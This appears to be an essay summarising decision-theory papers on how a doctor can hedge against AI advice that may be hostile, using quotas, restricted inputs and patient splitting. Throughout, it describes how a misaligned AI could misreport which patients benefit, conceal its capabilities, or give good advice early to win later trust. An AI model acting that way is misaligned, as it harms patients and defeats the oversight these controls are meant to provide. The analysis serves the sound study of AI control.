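Another criticism is that distrust can persist whatever the evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study the choice between a new policy and the status quo when even a large sample may not show which is better. If the status quo has a known payoff, as leaving patients untreated does here, a policymaker who looks only at the worst case can do no better than to keep it, whatever the data show. Montiel Olea and colleagues call this worst-case criterion "ultra-pessimistic", a complaint that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951.

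The complaint applies fully to a doctor who sets a to zero and would ignore the AI however good its record. It is much weaker against a doctor who ignores the AI because a is 0.4. That doctor takes seriously the possibility that the AI is aligned, assumes the worst only about how a misaligned AI would behave, and would stop ignoring the AI if evidence raised the value of a enough.

Distrust can make such evidence hard to collect, though. The economist Manski warns that deferring to the status quo can prevent a society from learning the merits of an innovation. How serious this is depends on the default. In a group where 80% benefit, the doctor treats everyone, and can record the AI's advice without following it and later check whether the patients it would have left out failed to benefit. In the 30% group, nobody gets an ablation, so the doctor never learns whom it would have helped. To find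 out, the doctor has to treat some patients who would otherwise go untreated, with an average loss of 0.4 per patient if they are chosen at random.

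## The first case for hedging: limit how many patients the AI can affect

A doctor who distrusts the AI gives up everything an aligned AI could offer, but trusting it would let a hostile AI affect every patient in the group. The doctor can instead give the AI information that lets it affect only a small share of the patients. Fudenberg and Liang built their 2025 model around this option, which scores higher than both trust and distrust in some groups.

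### How a report leads to treatment

The procedure is the same as in the paper's opening example. The doctor picks an extra attribute that splits the group. The AI knows how the attribute relates to benefit and reports a chance of benefit for each part. The doctor checks that the reported chances average to the base rate p, then treats every part with a reported chance of at least 1/2.

Almost anything can serve as the attribute, even having a TikTok account, which is common among young patients and rare among older ones. Fudenberg and Liang assume that so many attributes exist that the doctor can find or construct one with any desired frequency. The doctor needs to know only the attribute's frequency, which is easier to verify than a link to treatment outcomes.

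The check against the base rate resembles one in Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022). In their model, a sender runs a test that assigns a message to each object, and the receiver can observe how often each message occurs. The sender can secretly switch to a different test, but only if the message frequencies stay the same. Lin and Liu ask when a sender would have no reason to switch. A hostile AI always has a reason to switch, so the doctor has to expect a report that gets the number of beneficiaries right but misidentifies which patients they are.

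The check is unreliable if the doctor's base rate is wrong. If the doctor believes that 40% of a group benefit when only 30% do, an honest report fails the check, while a hostile AI can pass it by fitting its lie to the doctor's figure.

### How many patients the AI can get treated

To get a share s of the group treated, the AI has to report that at least half of those patients benefit, which is s/2 of the group. It can't report more beneficiaries than the base rate p allows, so s/2 is at most p, and s is at most 2p. If 40 of 100 patients benefit, the AI can get at most 80 treated.

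Suppose the attribute singles out a share q of the group. The AI can justify treating the remaining 1 − q only if that share is at most 2p, so q must be at least 1 − 2p. If q is smaller, the AI can affect only the patients whom the attribute singles out.

In the 40% group, 1 − 2p is 20%. If the attribute singles out 19 of 100 patients, the AI would have to report that at least 40.5 of the other 81 benefit, but the doctor knows that only 40 of the 100 benefit. The limit depends on the base rate the doctor uses in the check, so it holds even if that rate is wrong.

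When q is below the limit, the worst case is that the doctor treats the singled-out patients and none of them benefits, for a payoff of −q. The best case is that they all benefit, for a payoff of q. (This assumes that q is no larger than p.)

When q reaches the limit, a hostile AI can tell a second, more damaging lie. It can keep the singled-out patients, who would all have benefited, from being treated and get everyone else treated. Treating the whole group would lose 1 − 2p, and leaving out the singled-out patients loses a further q. The worst case drops from −q to −(1 − 2p) − q, while the best case stays at q.

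For the 40% group, the results are:

| Patients singled out, per 100 | Patients the AI can get treated | Worst-case payoff | Best-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Just under 20 | Just under 20 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 20 or 80 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 30 or 70 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 40 or 60 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

At 20 patients the worst-case loss doubles and the best case doesn't improve. The doctor should therefore stay just under 20, since the rule is to treat at a reported chance of exactly 1/2. This is the *hedge point*. Written as (worst case, best case), the doctor has three main options:

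- distrust, at (0, 0)
- the hedge, at (−1/5, 1/5)
- trust, at (−3/5, 2/5).

Singling out 30 patients is never the best choice. A doctor who tossed a coin to choose between the hedge and trust would have, on average, the same best case of 0.3 and a better worst case, −0.4 instead of −0.5.

A more detailed attribute doesn't help either. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the doctor can always do at least as well with a yes-or-no attribute. An aligned AI needs only one split, between patients to treat and patients not to treat, and any further detail gives a hostile AI more ways to lie. Several rare attributes are as good as one if together they single out no more patients than the limit allows. For example, a doctor who will accept at most 10 mistreated patients per 100 in the 30% group could single out one segment of 10, or several smaller segments that add up to 10.

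### When the hedge is best

With alignment weight a, the three options in the 40% group score as follows:

- Distrust scores 0.
- The hedge scores 0.2a − 0.2(1 − a) = 0.4a − 0.2.
- Trust scores 0.4a − 0.6(1 − a) = a − 0.6.

Distrust is best when a is below 1/2, the hedge is best between 1/2 and 2/3, and trust is best above 2/3. At a = 0.6, for example, the hedge scores 0.04 per patient, while trust and distrust both score 0.

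The same comparison works for any base rate between 1/3 and 1/2. Moving from trust to the hedge reduces the share singled out from p to 1 − 2p, which lowers the best-case payoff by 3p − 1. It also raises the worst-case payoff from −(1 − p) to −(1 − 2p), an improvement of p. Trust is better when

a × (3p − 1) > (1 − a) × p,

which is when a is above p/(4p − 1).

The hedge's advantage over the better of trust and distrust is largest at a = 1 − p, where those two score the same. The advantage there is (1 − 2p)² per patient.

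| Base rate p | Share the hedge exposes | Hedge is best for a between | Largest advantage per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 32% | 0.5 and 0.94 | 0.102 |
| 0.35 | 30% | 0.5 and 0.875 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.5 and 0.67 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 0.5 and 0.56 | 0.010 |
| 0.48 | 4% | 0.5 and 0.52 | 0.002 |

When the base rate p is below 1/3, there is no separate hedge point. To get the full benefit of an aligned AI, the doctor needs an attribute that singles out a share p of patients. Since p is then less than 1 − 2p, this attribute is already rare enough to rule out the second lie. Exposing fewer patients lowers the best-case payoff by as much as it raises the worst-case payoff, so the choice is all or nothing, as it is when the doctor fixes the number of treatments.

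The doctor's policy changes only slightly at the 1/3 threshold. At a = 0.8, a doctor trusts the AI in a group where 33% benefit and hedges in a group where 34% benefit, but this means singling out 33 patients per 100 in the first group and 32 in the second.

When the base rate p is above 1/2, the default is to treat everyone, so the AI can only influence who is left out, and the hedge limits that share to 2p − 1. By the same reasoning as before, a separate hedge point exists up to a base rate of 2/3, and trust is better when a is above (1 − p)/(3 − 4p). At a base rate of 1/2, the limit is zero, so the hedge is the same as distrust.

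### What the hedge owes to the one-half rule

The second lie works because the doctor treats anyone with a reported chance of at least 1/2. Suppose the doctor in the 40% group singled out 40 patients but committed to treating only patients with a reported chance above 2/3. The AI could not get the other 60 treated, because even if it reported that all 40 beneficiaries were among them, their chance would be exactly 2/3. The worst case would be −0.4 and the best case 0.4. At a = 0.6, this rule scores 0.08, twice as much as the hedge.

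In less extreme cases, the stricter rule would leave untreated some patients who really do have a 60% chance of benefit. The rule is also hard to keep to, because a doctor who believed a report of 60% would want to act on it. Fixing the number of treatments at 40, as in the 2026 version, blocks the second lie in the same way.

This makes the hedge most useful to a doctor who can choose what the AI sees but can't control what happens after it reports. For example, a hospital's guidelines might entitle every patient to an ablation if the estimated chance of benefit is at least 50%. With a quota or a stricter rule, the 40% group would be like the 30% group, and the doctor would have no reason to hedge.

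### Which groups to hedge first

A hospital has many patient groups, and the same AI may advise on all of them. Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which only two groups have base rates between 1/3 and 2/3. In one, 65% of patients benefit, and in the other 52% do.

The default in both groups is to treat everyone. In the 65% group, the hedge uses an attribute that singles out 30 of 100 patients. The AI could stop the other 70 from being treated only by reporting that fewer than 35 of them benefit. It can't report that, because 65 people in the group benefit and at most 30 of them are among the singled-out patients, so at least 35 of the other 70 must benefit. In the 52% group, the hedge lets the AI affect only 4 of 100 patients.

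| Base rate | Policy | Worst-case payoff | Best-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Distrust | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | Hedge, exposing 30% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | Trust | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.52 | Distrust | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.52 | Hedge, exposing 4% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.52 | Trust | −0.48 | 0.52 |

A doctor who is certain that the AI is aligned trusts it in every group. As a falls, the doctor starts to hedge, first in the 65% group at 0.875 and then in the 52% group at about 0.52. At 1/2, the doctor switches from hedging to distrust in every group at once, because in each group the switch gives up one unit of best-case payoff for every unit of worst-case payoff it gains.

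The doctor should hedge in the 65% group first, because hedging there lowers the best-case payoff by only 0.05 and raises the worst-case payoff by 0.35. In the 52% group, hedging lowers the best-case payoff by 0.44 and raises the worst-case payoff by 0.48, so it is hardly worth doing unless the AI is almost as likely to be hostile as aligned. In general, among groups with base rates between 1/3 and 2/3, the doctor should start with those whose base rates are farthest from 1/2.

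Outside that range, the doctor trusts the AI until a falls to 1/2, so those groups don't follow this order. At a = 0.7, for instance, the doctor should trust the AI in a 30% group, hedge in a 35% group and trust it again in a 45% group. The doctor hedges in the 35% group because a small cut in the AI's influence prevents the most harm there.

### If the AI and the facts are not on the same side

All these scores are still based on the formula's assumption that the facts favour the doctor exactly when the AI is aligned. But whether a pattern in a patient's arrhythmias predicts benefit doesn't depend on the aims of the AI that studies it.

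In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Fudenberg and Liang separate the two for a single group with a base rate below 1/3. They give the facts their own weight, β, the probability that the facts are adverse. One example is the 30% group, where an attribute singles out 30 of 100 patients.

| | All 30 singled-out patients benefit | None of the 30 benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hostile AI | 0 | −0.3 |

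If all 30 benefit and the AI is hostile, it does the most harm by reporting that the attribute is irrelevant. The doctor then treats nobody, and the payoff is 0. If none of the 30 benefits and the AI is aligned, it reports that the other 70 have a 43% chance of benefiting, and the doctor again treats nobody.

The expected payoff from trust is

0.3 × [a(1 − β) − (1 − a)β] = 0.3 × (a − β),

so trust beats distrust when a is above β. The original formula is the special case in which β equals 1 − a, meaning that the facts are as likely to be adverse as the AI is to be hostile. If the doctor thinks that a is 0.7 but that most attributes turn out to be useless, with β at 0.8, the original formula recommends trust and the new one recommends distrust.

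When β is low, the rule recommends trusting the AI too often. Suppose β is 0.3 and a is 0.4. The rule recommends trust, for an expected payoff of 0.03. But a doctor who thought there was a 70% chance that all 30 patients benefit could treat them without asking the AI, for an expected payoff of 0.12. Once this option is included, trust is best only when a is above the larger of β and 1 − β. This is the threshold from the case for trust, applied to a group with a base rate of 1 − β, and it is never below one half.

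The appendix doesn't cover base rates between 1/3 and 2/3, which are the ones with a separate hedge point. Its method can be applied to the 40% group, though, with these results:

| AI | Facts | Hedge | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Favourable | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Aligned | Adverse | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | Favourable | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hostile | Adverse | −0.2 | −0.6 |

If we weight the four cases by a and β, the hedge scores higher than both trust and distrust when a is between β and (1 + 3β)/(3 + β). At β = 1/2, that range is 0.5 to 0.71, slightly wider than the original 0.5 to 0.67. At β = 0.8, it is 0.8 to 0.89. So the case for hedging in this group doesn't depend on the facts and the AI being on the same side.

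The exact ranges are less reliable, because the method still assumes different facts depending on the AI's aim. The −0.1 for trust assumes a nearly irrelevant attribute, which is the most favourable case for a doctor facing a hostile AI. The most favourable case with an aligned AI is an attribute that identifies every beneficiary, but a hostile AI could use that same attribute to cause a loss of 0.6. The adverse cases have the opposite problem, because they assume the attribute is useless to an aligned AI and perfectly informative to a hostile one.

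The 2025 paper leaves open what happens if the doctor consults the AI repeatedly or if the range of possible facts depends on how detailed the attribute is.

It is also an open question whether the advice to use a yes-or-no attribute holds if the AI may be partly aligned. Fudenberg and Liang note that their reasoning behind this advice would extend to more than two possible treatments, but not to a third type of AI whose aims only partly match the doctor's.

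## Hedging with treatment quotas and restricted inputs

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang let the doctor combine a treatment quota with success-probability bounds. These bounds limit how low or high any patient's chance of benefit can be, given the AI's inputs. The doctor can set both the quota and the bounds differently for each patient group. In the model, the AI knows exactly how its inputs relate to benefit, and it chooses patients to fill the quota.

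### What a quota does alone

When there is a quota but the AI's inputs are unrestricted, the frontier for the 40% group is a straight line from (0, 0) to (−2/5, 2/5), where the first coordinate is the worst case.

The 2025 hedge point, (−1/5, 1/5), is the midpoint of that line. The doctor can still choose it by setting a quota of 20 patients in 100, but it is never the only best choice. A quota of 40 scores higher when a is above 1/2, ignoring the AI scores higher when a is below 1/2, and all three score the same when a is 1/2.

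Fudenberg and Liang therefore caution against relying on quotas alone, because if a quota of 40 patients is a bad bet, lowering it to 10 reduces the expected loss without making the bet worthwhile.

Quotas can do more than this when the adviser is merely biased. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) studies a firm that sees each job applicant's test result, while a hiring manager also forms a private impression at interview. The firm can set an acceptance rate for each test result and let the manager choose whom to accept. The test result corresponds to the patient group, and the acceptance rate to the quota. In an example from the 2019 draft, a firm accepts nobody from the lowest of four score bands, and 10%, 25% and 50% from the next three.

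This works because the manager's favourites are better applicants on average, despite the manager's biases. The draft also considers a manager whose ranking is the reverse of the firm's. Without test results, the firm then does better by hiring at random.

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) shows that a quota gives the best guarantee against an unknown bias if the person making the decisions and the person setting the quota agree on who should rank higher. For example, if a school requires a teacher to give an A to the top 10% of students, a harsh teacher and a lenient one will both rank the students honestly, provided they agree that better students deserve higher grades. But a hostile AI would give the treatments to the patients least likely to benefit, so a quota would limit how many patients it can harm without changing how it ranks them.

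### What restricted inputs add

Fudenberg and Liang's main example is a group in which 4/9 of patients benefit, with an alignment weight of a = 3/8. The AI is more likely hostile than aligned, so a quota alone can't make it worth using. A quota of 4/9 with unrestricted inputs scores

3/8 × 4/9 − 5/8 × 4/9 = −1/9.

Now suppose the doctor restricts the AI's inputs so that a patient's chance of benefit, given those inputs, is never below 1/3 but can be as high as 1. The doctor also cuts the quota to 1/6 of patients. In a group of 90 patients, 40 would benefit from treatment, and the AI assigns 15 treatments.

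In the best case, the inputs identify 15 patients who are certain to benefit. The other 75 each have a 1/3 chance, which accounts for the remaining 25 beneficiaries. An aligned AI treats the 15, for a payoff of 15/90, or 1/6. A hostile AI treats 15 of the 75 instead. Five of them benefit and ten don't, so it loses 5/90, or 1/18. The weighted score is

3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36.

The restriction helps because it reduces the damage from each bad treatment more than the benefit from each good one. Each treatment chosen by an aligned AI still gains 1, but each one chosen by a hostile AI now loses only 1/3. However, the restriction also hides 25 of the 40 beneficiaries among the other 75 patients, so even an aligned AI cannot find them.

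In Dworczak and Smolin's model, a hostile AI could jam the advice at this value of a, but the quota prevents that here. With 15 recommendations in total, a recommended patient benefits with probability 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 1/3 = 7/12, which is above the treatment threshold.

Neither control would be enough alone. The table shows how high *a* must be for following the AI to beat the default in this group, assuming the inputs are as informative as the bounds allow.

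| Controls | Value of a needed |
|---|---|
| None | above 5/9 |
| Restricted inputs only | above 5/8 |
| Quota only | above 1/2 |
| Quota and restricted inputs | above 1/4 |

Restricting the inputs without a quota makes using the AI harder to justify, because a hostile AI can then recommend all 75 of the poorer candidates.

In the 40% group, the two controls together also do better than the 2025 hedge. For each best-case payoff, the table gives the worst case that the doctor has to accept. (The 2025 figure for a best case of 0.3 comes from tossing a coin between the hedge and trust.)

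| Best-case payoff | Worst case, 2025 version | Worst case, quota alone | Worst case, quota and restricted inputs | Lower bound on the chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 | 33% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 25% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.21 | 14% |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.40 | 0% |

The last column shows the lower bound that the doctor sets. Raising this bound makes the AI safer per treatment but leaves it with fewer useful treatments to assign.

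### How tight the lower bound should be

Call the lower bound t and leave the upper bound at 1. If a share r of the group is certain to benefit and everyone else has a chance of t, the average must equal the base rate:

r + (1 − r)t = p, so r = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is the right quota whenever the AI is worth using. A larger quota would force even an aligned AI to treat patients whose chance is only t, while a smaller one would shrink the possible gain and loss in proportion.

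Each treatment gains 1 if the AI is aligned and loses 1 − 2t if it is hostile, so the score is

r × [a − (1 − a)(1 − 2t)] = (p − t)/(1 − t) − 2(1 − a)(p − t).

A small increase in t lowers the first term at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − t)² and adds to the score at a rate of 2(1 − a) through the second. The best t makes these rates equal:

t = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2(1 − a))).

Fudenberg and Liang prove the same formula in their appendix, with η in place of 1 − a. At p = 4/9 and a = 3/8, the fraction under the root is 4/9, so t is 1/3, as in the example.

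The formula applies when it gives a value between 0 and p. When a is above (1 + p)/2, the result is negative, and the doctor should leave the inputs unrestricted. When a is at or below (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p), the result is p or more. Inputs with a lower bound of p can't distinguish between patients, so the doctor should ignore the AI.

For the group with p = 4/9, the best policies are:

| a | Lower bound t | Quota | Score per patient | Best score with a quota alone |
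|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Relying on an AI that is probably hostile can therefore help, but only slightly. At a = 0.2, the doctor lets the AI choose about 6 patients in 100, and the expected gain is equivalent to 3 successful treatments per 1,000 patients.

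### Why only one side needs a limit

The doctor limits how low the inputs can push a patient's chance of benefit, but not how high. In a group where the default is to treat nobody, information that proves a patient will benefit is of no use to a hostile AI, because the most the AI can do is leave that patient untreated, as the default would. Information that proves a patient won't benefit is much more dangerous, because the AI can use it to fill the quota with such patients.

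Lowering the upper bound would make things worse. Suppose the doctor in the 4/9 group kept the lower bound at 1/3 but capped the chance of benefit at 2/3. The most informative inputs would then sort the 90 patients into 30 with a 2/3 chance and 60 with a 1/3 chance. With a quota of 30, an aligned AI gains 10 in total and a hostile AI loses 10. With no cap and a quota of 15, an aligned AI gains 15 and a hostile AI loses 5.

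When most patients benefit, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI chooses whom to leave out. The doctor should then allow inputs that can prove a patient won't benefit and limit those that can prove a patient will. Suppose there are 80 patients with a base rate of 7/10, so 56 benefit, and no input can raise a patient's chance of benefiting above 80%. The doctor lets the AI exempt ten patients. An aligned AI exempts ten who would not benefit, which is better than the default by 10. At worst, a hostile AI exempts ten patients with an 80% chance of benefiting, which is worse than the default by 8 − 2 = 6 on average. Relying on the AI is better than treating everyone if a, the probability that the AI is aligned, is above 6/16, or 0.375.

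### Which groups to rely on longest

The table applies the formulas above to the three age groups in Fudenberg and Liang's second example, with base rates above 1/2 handled as the mirror image of those below. The AI's share is the share of patients it may select for treatment or, where the default is to treat everyone, for exemption from treatment.

| Age group | Base rate | Default | Inputs unrestricted when a is above | AI's share at a = 0.5 | Reliance ends when a falls to |
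|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 0.72 | 25% | 0.10 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everyone | 0.65 | 16% | 0.29 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 0.55 | 5% | 0.44 |

As *a* decreases, the doctor stops relying on the AI first for the over-75s, then for the middle group, and finally for the youngest. In the 2025 version, the doctor switched to distrust in every group at once, at *a* = 1/2.

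The cutoffs follow from the smallest and safest use of the AI. Suppose the doctor raises the lower bound almost to the base rate, which leaves room for only a few treatments. A hostile AI can then do little worse than treat patients at random, for an average loss of 1 − 2p per treatment. An aligned AI still finds a few certain beneficiaries, for a gain of 1 each. Relying on the AI is worthwhile if

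a × 1 > (1 − a) × (1 − 2p), which means a > (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p).

In the youngest group, a randomly chosen treatment loses only 1/9 on average, so the doctor can rely on the AI even if the probability that it is aligned is just over 0.10. Among the over-75s, a random treatment loses 0.8, and no choice of inputs can reduce the loss from a hostile AI below that. The doctor can rely on the AI at the lowest probabilities of alignment in groups near the treatment threshold, because bad treatment choices do the least harm there.

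The youngest group is also the first in which the doctor should restrict the inputs, once a falls below 0.72. Restricting them gives more protection in this group because a high lower bound is possible there.

This order assumes that the doctor can tailor the inputs to each group. If the bounds are fixed, the order depends on each group's gain per unit of risk. Suppose the AI's inputs are unrestricted for the youngest patients but can't put anyone over 75 below a 9% chance of benefit. As a falls, the doctor should stop relying on the AI at 0.5 for the youngest and at 0.45 for the oldest, so at a = 0.47 the doctor should use it only for the oldest.

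### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

Let the treatment threshold be θ, which is h/(b + h) if a needed treatment is worth b and an unneeded one costs h. Fudenberg and Liang show that the doctor should still restrict only one side of the inputs, but the order of the groups changes. They rank groups by

- (θ − p)/(1 − p) if p is below both θ and 1/2
- (p − θ)/p if p is at least as high as both.

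These are also the values of a at which reliance ends. Below the threshold, an aligned AI's treatment gains b, while a random treatment loses h(1 − p) − bp on average. Comparing the two gives the first formula, and the same comparison for exemptions gives the second.

If the harm of an unneeded ablation is three times the benefit of a needed one, θ is 3/4. Patients aged 18–39 should then stop relying on the AI when a falls below 0.55, and those over 75 when it falls below 0.72, so neither group should use an AI that is more likely hostile than aligned.

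The middle group's base rate of 70% is now below the threshold, so its default changes to treating nobody. Fudenberg and Liang leave out groups with base rates between 1/2 and θ, which need a separate analysis. The same small bet, a few certain beneficiaries against a few random patients, is worth taking in the middle group whenever a is above about 0.17. With these stakes, as a falls, the doctor should keep relying on the AI longest for patients aged 40–75, not for the youngest.

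### Can the doctor know the bounds?

All the results for a below 1/2 depend on the doctor knowing how informative the AI's inputs can be. Fudenberg and Liang assume there are enough possible inputs for the doctor to select or construct some with any bounds on informativeness. They leave it to future work to derive the bounds from the statistical properties of actual inputs.

A wrong bound can easily turn the expected gain into a loss. In the example with a = 3/8 and a quota of 1/6, if the inputs can identify patients who are certain not to benefit, a hostile AI loses 15 instead of 5, and the score falls from 1/36 to −1/24. The doctor breaks even if the true lower bound is 1/5. If the bound is either 1/3, as believed, or 0, the doctor must be at least 60% sure that it is 1/3 to avoid an expected loss.

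The mistake matters less when the AI is probably aligned. At a = 0.6, the best policy for this group has a lower bound of 1/6 and a quota of 1/3. If the true lower bound is 0, the policy still scores 0.067, less than the 0.089 from a quota alone but better than ignoring the AI.

The inputs could also be less informative than the bounds allow. If they don't help predict who will benefit, even an aligned AI has to fill the quota with patients who have a 4/9 chance of benefiting, and each treatment loses 1/9 on average. Where the default is to treat nobody, the doctor can avoid this by making the quota a maximum. An aligned AI would then leave it unfilled, and a hostile AI would do no more harm than before. Frankel's 2019 draft has a similar result for hiring. A firm that is uncertain only about the manager's bias has no reason to offer a choice of acceptance rates, but it may have one if it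 is uncertain about how much the manager knows.

To guarantee a lower bound, a doctor could restrict the AI's inputs. Fudenberg and Liang mention banning some inputs, making them coarser or using privacy-preserving transformations. One simple transformation is to replace the records of three patients in four with records drawn at random from the same group, without telling the AI which. In the 4/9 group, even a record that would have ruled out benefit then implies a chance of benefit of 3/4 × 4/9, or 1/3. The doctor gets the desired lower bound without knowing how records relate to benefit.

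But scrambling also weakens favourable records. A record that would have proved benefit now implies only a 1/4 + 1/3, or 7/12, chance of benefit. An aligned AI gains 1/6 per treatment and a hostile one loses 1/3, so the doctor should rely on the AI only if a is above 2/3, compared with 1/2 without scrambling. The same problem arises in every group with a base rate below 1/2, because scrambling pulls all the estimates towards a number that is already below the threshold. To improve the trade-off, the doctor has to scramble the unfavourable records and leave the favourable ones intact, which requires some idea of which records are favourable.

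A doctor who has that knowledge may not need the AI. Suppose 15 of the 90 patients carry a genetic marker, and the doctor is sure that carriers benefit at least as often as other patients. Non-carriers then have at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, because at most 15 of the 40 beneficiaries are carriers. This gives exactly the bounds in the example. But the doctor could treat the 15 carriers without consulting the AI. The best case is again a gain of 15, and the worst case, in which carriers benefit no more often than other patients, is a loss of about 1.7 instead of 5. The AI is useful only when the data are too complex for the doctor to tell which records are promising, and the doctor will then find it much harder to be sure that no record can reveal a patient who won't benefit.

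The doctor could ask the AI to find patients with almost no chance of benefit. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats an AI's aims and information as unknown, and assumes that an AI can conceal its capabilities but can't fake ones it lacks. If the AI finds such patients, the doctor learns that the bound is wrong, but if it finds none, the bound may still be wrong because the AI may be hiding what it can do. The doctor could instead search past records with ordinary statistical methods, but a more capable AI might still find patterns that those methods miss.

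## Splitting patients, or softening extreme advice

Treatment quotas and restricted inputs limit what the AI can do. A doctor can also follow its advice only partly, either by applying it to only some patients or by moderating it when it is extreme.

### Why averaging gives all or nothing

A doctor could follow the AI for a randomly chosen share δ of a group of patients and use the default action for the rest. This split never beats both following the AI for everyone and using the default for everyone on the weighted sum of best and worst cases, because that sum is linear in δ. The same is true of the coin toss between trust and distrust.

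The *minimax-regret* criterion, which Savage proposed in 1951, can favour a split. The doctor finds each policy's largest regret across all possible cases and picks the policy for which it is smallest, without needing a value of a. The split comes from using the largest regret, because an average of the regrets weighted by a would again be a straight line in δ.

Decision theory does not require a doctor to use this criterion. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the theory does not rank averaging, worst-case reasoning or minimax regret above the others. Manski prefers minimax regret because a policy whose maximum regret is small is close to the best achievable in every case.

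### Manski's case for dividing like patients

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that infects a whole community and kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

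Splitting patients between treatments looks better if people fall ill in two waves. The first wave then shows which treatment works, and everyone in the second wave survives.

Manski also gives a formula for choosing between a familiar treatment with a known payoff W and a new one whose payoff is somewhere between L and U. Suppose W lies between those bounds, so it isn't clear which treatment is better. If a share δ of people get the new treatment, the regret is (1 − δ)(U − W) when the new treatment is as good as it could be, and δ(W − L) when it is as bad as it could be. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

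δ = (U − W)/(U − L).

This is always between 0 and 1, so some people get each treatment. (With three or more treatments, a split isn't always best.)

In one of Manski's examples, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 of the four high-school grades on average. The district knows nothing about a new preparatory programme, so L is 0 and U is 4, and the formula assigns 32.5% of pupils to it. As the first pupils move through high school, the bounds narrow and the share assigned to the programme rises to 40%, then 50%, then 70%, and reaches 100% after four years.

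The argument for splitting a group to learn what works is weaker for an AI's advice than for a school programme or a drug. A drug that works in the first wave of patients will normally work in the second, but a hostile AI could give good advice to the first wave to be trusted with the second. Sobel describes this problem with advisers who build up a reputation.

### For how many patients should the doctor follow the AI?

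This illustration applies Manski's formula to the doctor's problem, but it is not a result from Manski or from the papers on AI advice. The AI is fully informed, the base rate p is below 1/2, and the familiar treatment is the default, so W is 0. Following an aligned AI yields p, so U is p.

If the doctor limits treatment to a share p of the patients the AI advises on, following a hostile AI earns −p, and the formula gives δ = p/2p = 1/2. If the AI can recommend any number of treatments, a hostile one earns −(1 − p), and the formula gives δ = p. In the 30% group, the regrets per patient are:

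| Policy | Aligned AI | Hostile AI, number held to p | Hostile AI, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow it for 30% of patients | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Follow it for half | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Follow it for everyone | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With the limit, following the AI for half the patients cuts the largest regret from 0.30 to 0.15. Without the limit, the best split cuts it only to 0.21.

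These regrets compare the doctor with someone who knows the AI's aim, and who would therefore follow an aligned AI and ignore a hostile one. The answer changes if the comparison is with someone who knows exactly which patients benefit, and who therefore earns 0.3 whatever the AI's aim. With the number held to p, the doctor's regret is then 0.3(1 − δ) if the AI is aligned and 0.3(1 + δ) if it is hostile. The worst-case regret is 0.3(1 + δ), which grows with δ, so the doctor should choose δ = 0 and ignore the AI.

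Manski (2023) notes in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* that minimax regret and worst-case reasoning lead to the same choice when the best achievable payoff is the same in every state. Full information creates this situation, so minimax regret becomes the "ultra-pessimistic" rule it was meant to replace.

For this decision, the more reasonable benchmark is what the doctor would choose if they knew the AI's aim. Manski defines regret by comparison with the best option available to the decision-maker, and the options here are the possible values of δ. The full-information benchmark includes 30 missed beneficiaries in the doctor's regret even when the AI is hostile, although the doctor could not have found them by following or ignoring the AI. If the doctor had another way to find them, such as a diagnostic test, the test should be one of the options.

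The case for splitting, however, assumes that even the better-informed person knows only the AI's aim and not how it lies. Someone who knew that a hostile AI with a free hand reversed every recommendation could earn 0.3 by doing the opposite, and the best δ would again be 0. The assumption seems fair, since a hostile AI could change how it lies.

A doctor who knows a only roughly can use the same formula. Suppose a is between 0.4 and 0.7, and the doctor limits the number treated to p. In the 30% group, following the AI is then worth between −0.06 and 0.12 per patient. The doctor minimizes the largest possible loss, relative to someone who knows a, by following the AI for 0.12/0.18, or two thirds, of these patients.

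Even a doctor who knows *a* might want to split if harm grows faster than the number of patients harmed. Suppose a hospital counts n mistreated patients as a loss of n + n²/60, because a large cluster of bad outcomes would also damage trust in its doctors. At *a* = 0.6, letting the AI assign 30 treatments per 100 patients scores 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 45 = 0. Letting it assign 15 scores 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 18.75 = 1.5.

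### Randomising as protection from manipulation

Being willing to split patients can also make a decision-maker harder to manipulate. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies a policymaker who chooses a treatment using data from a researcher with an agenda. The researcher can't falsify the data but can withhold some of it.

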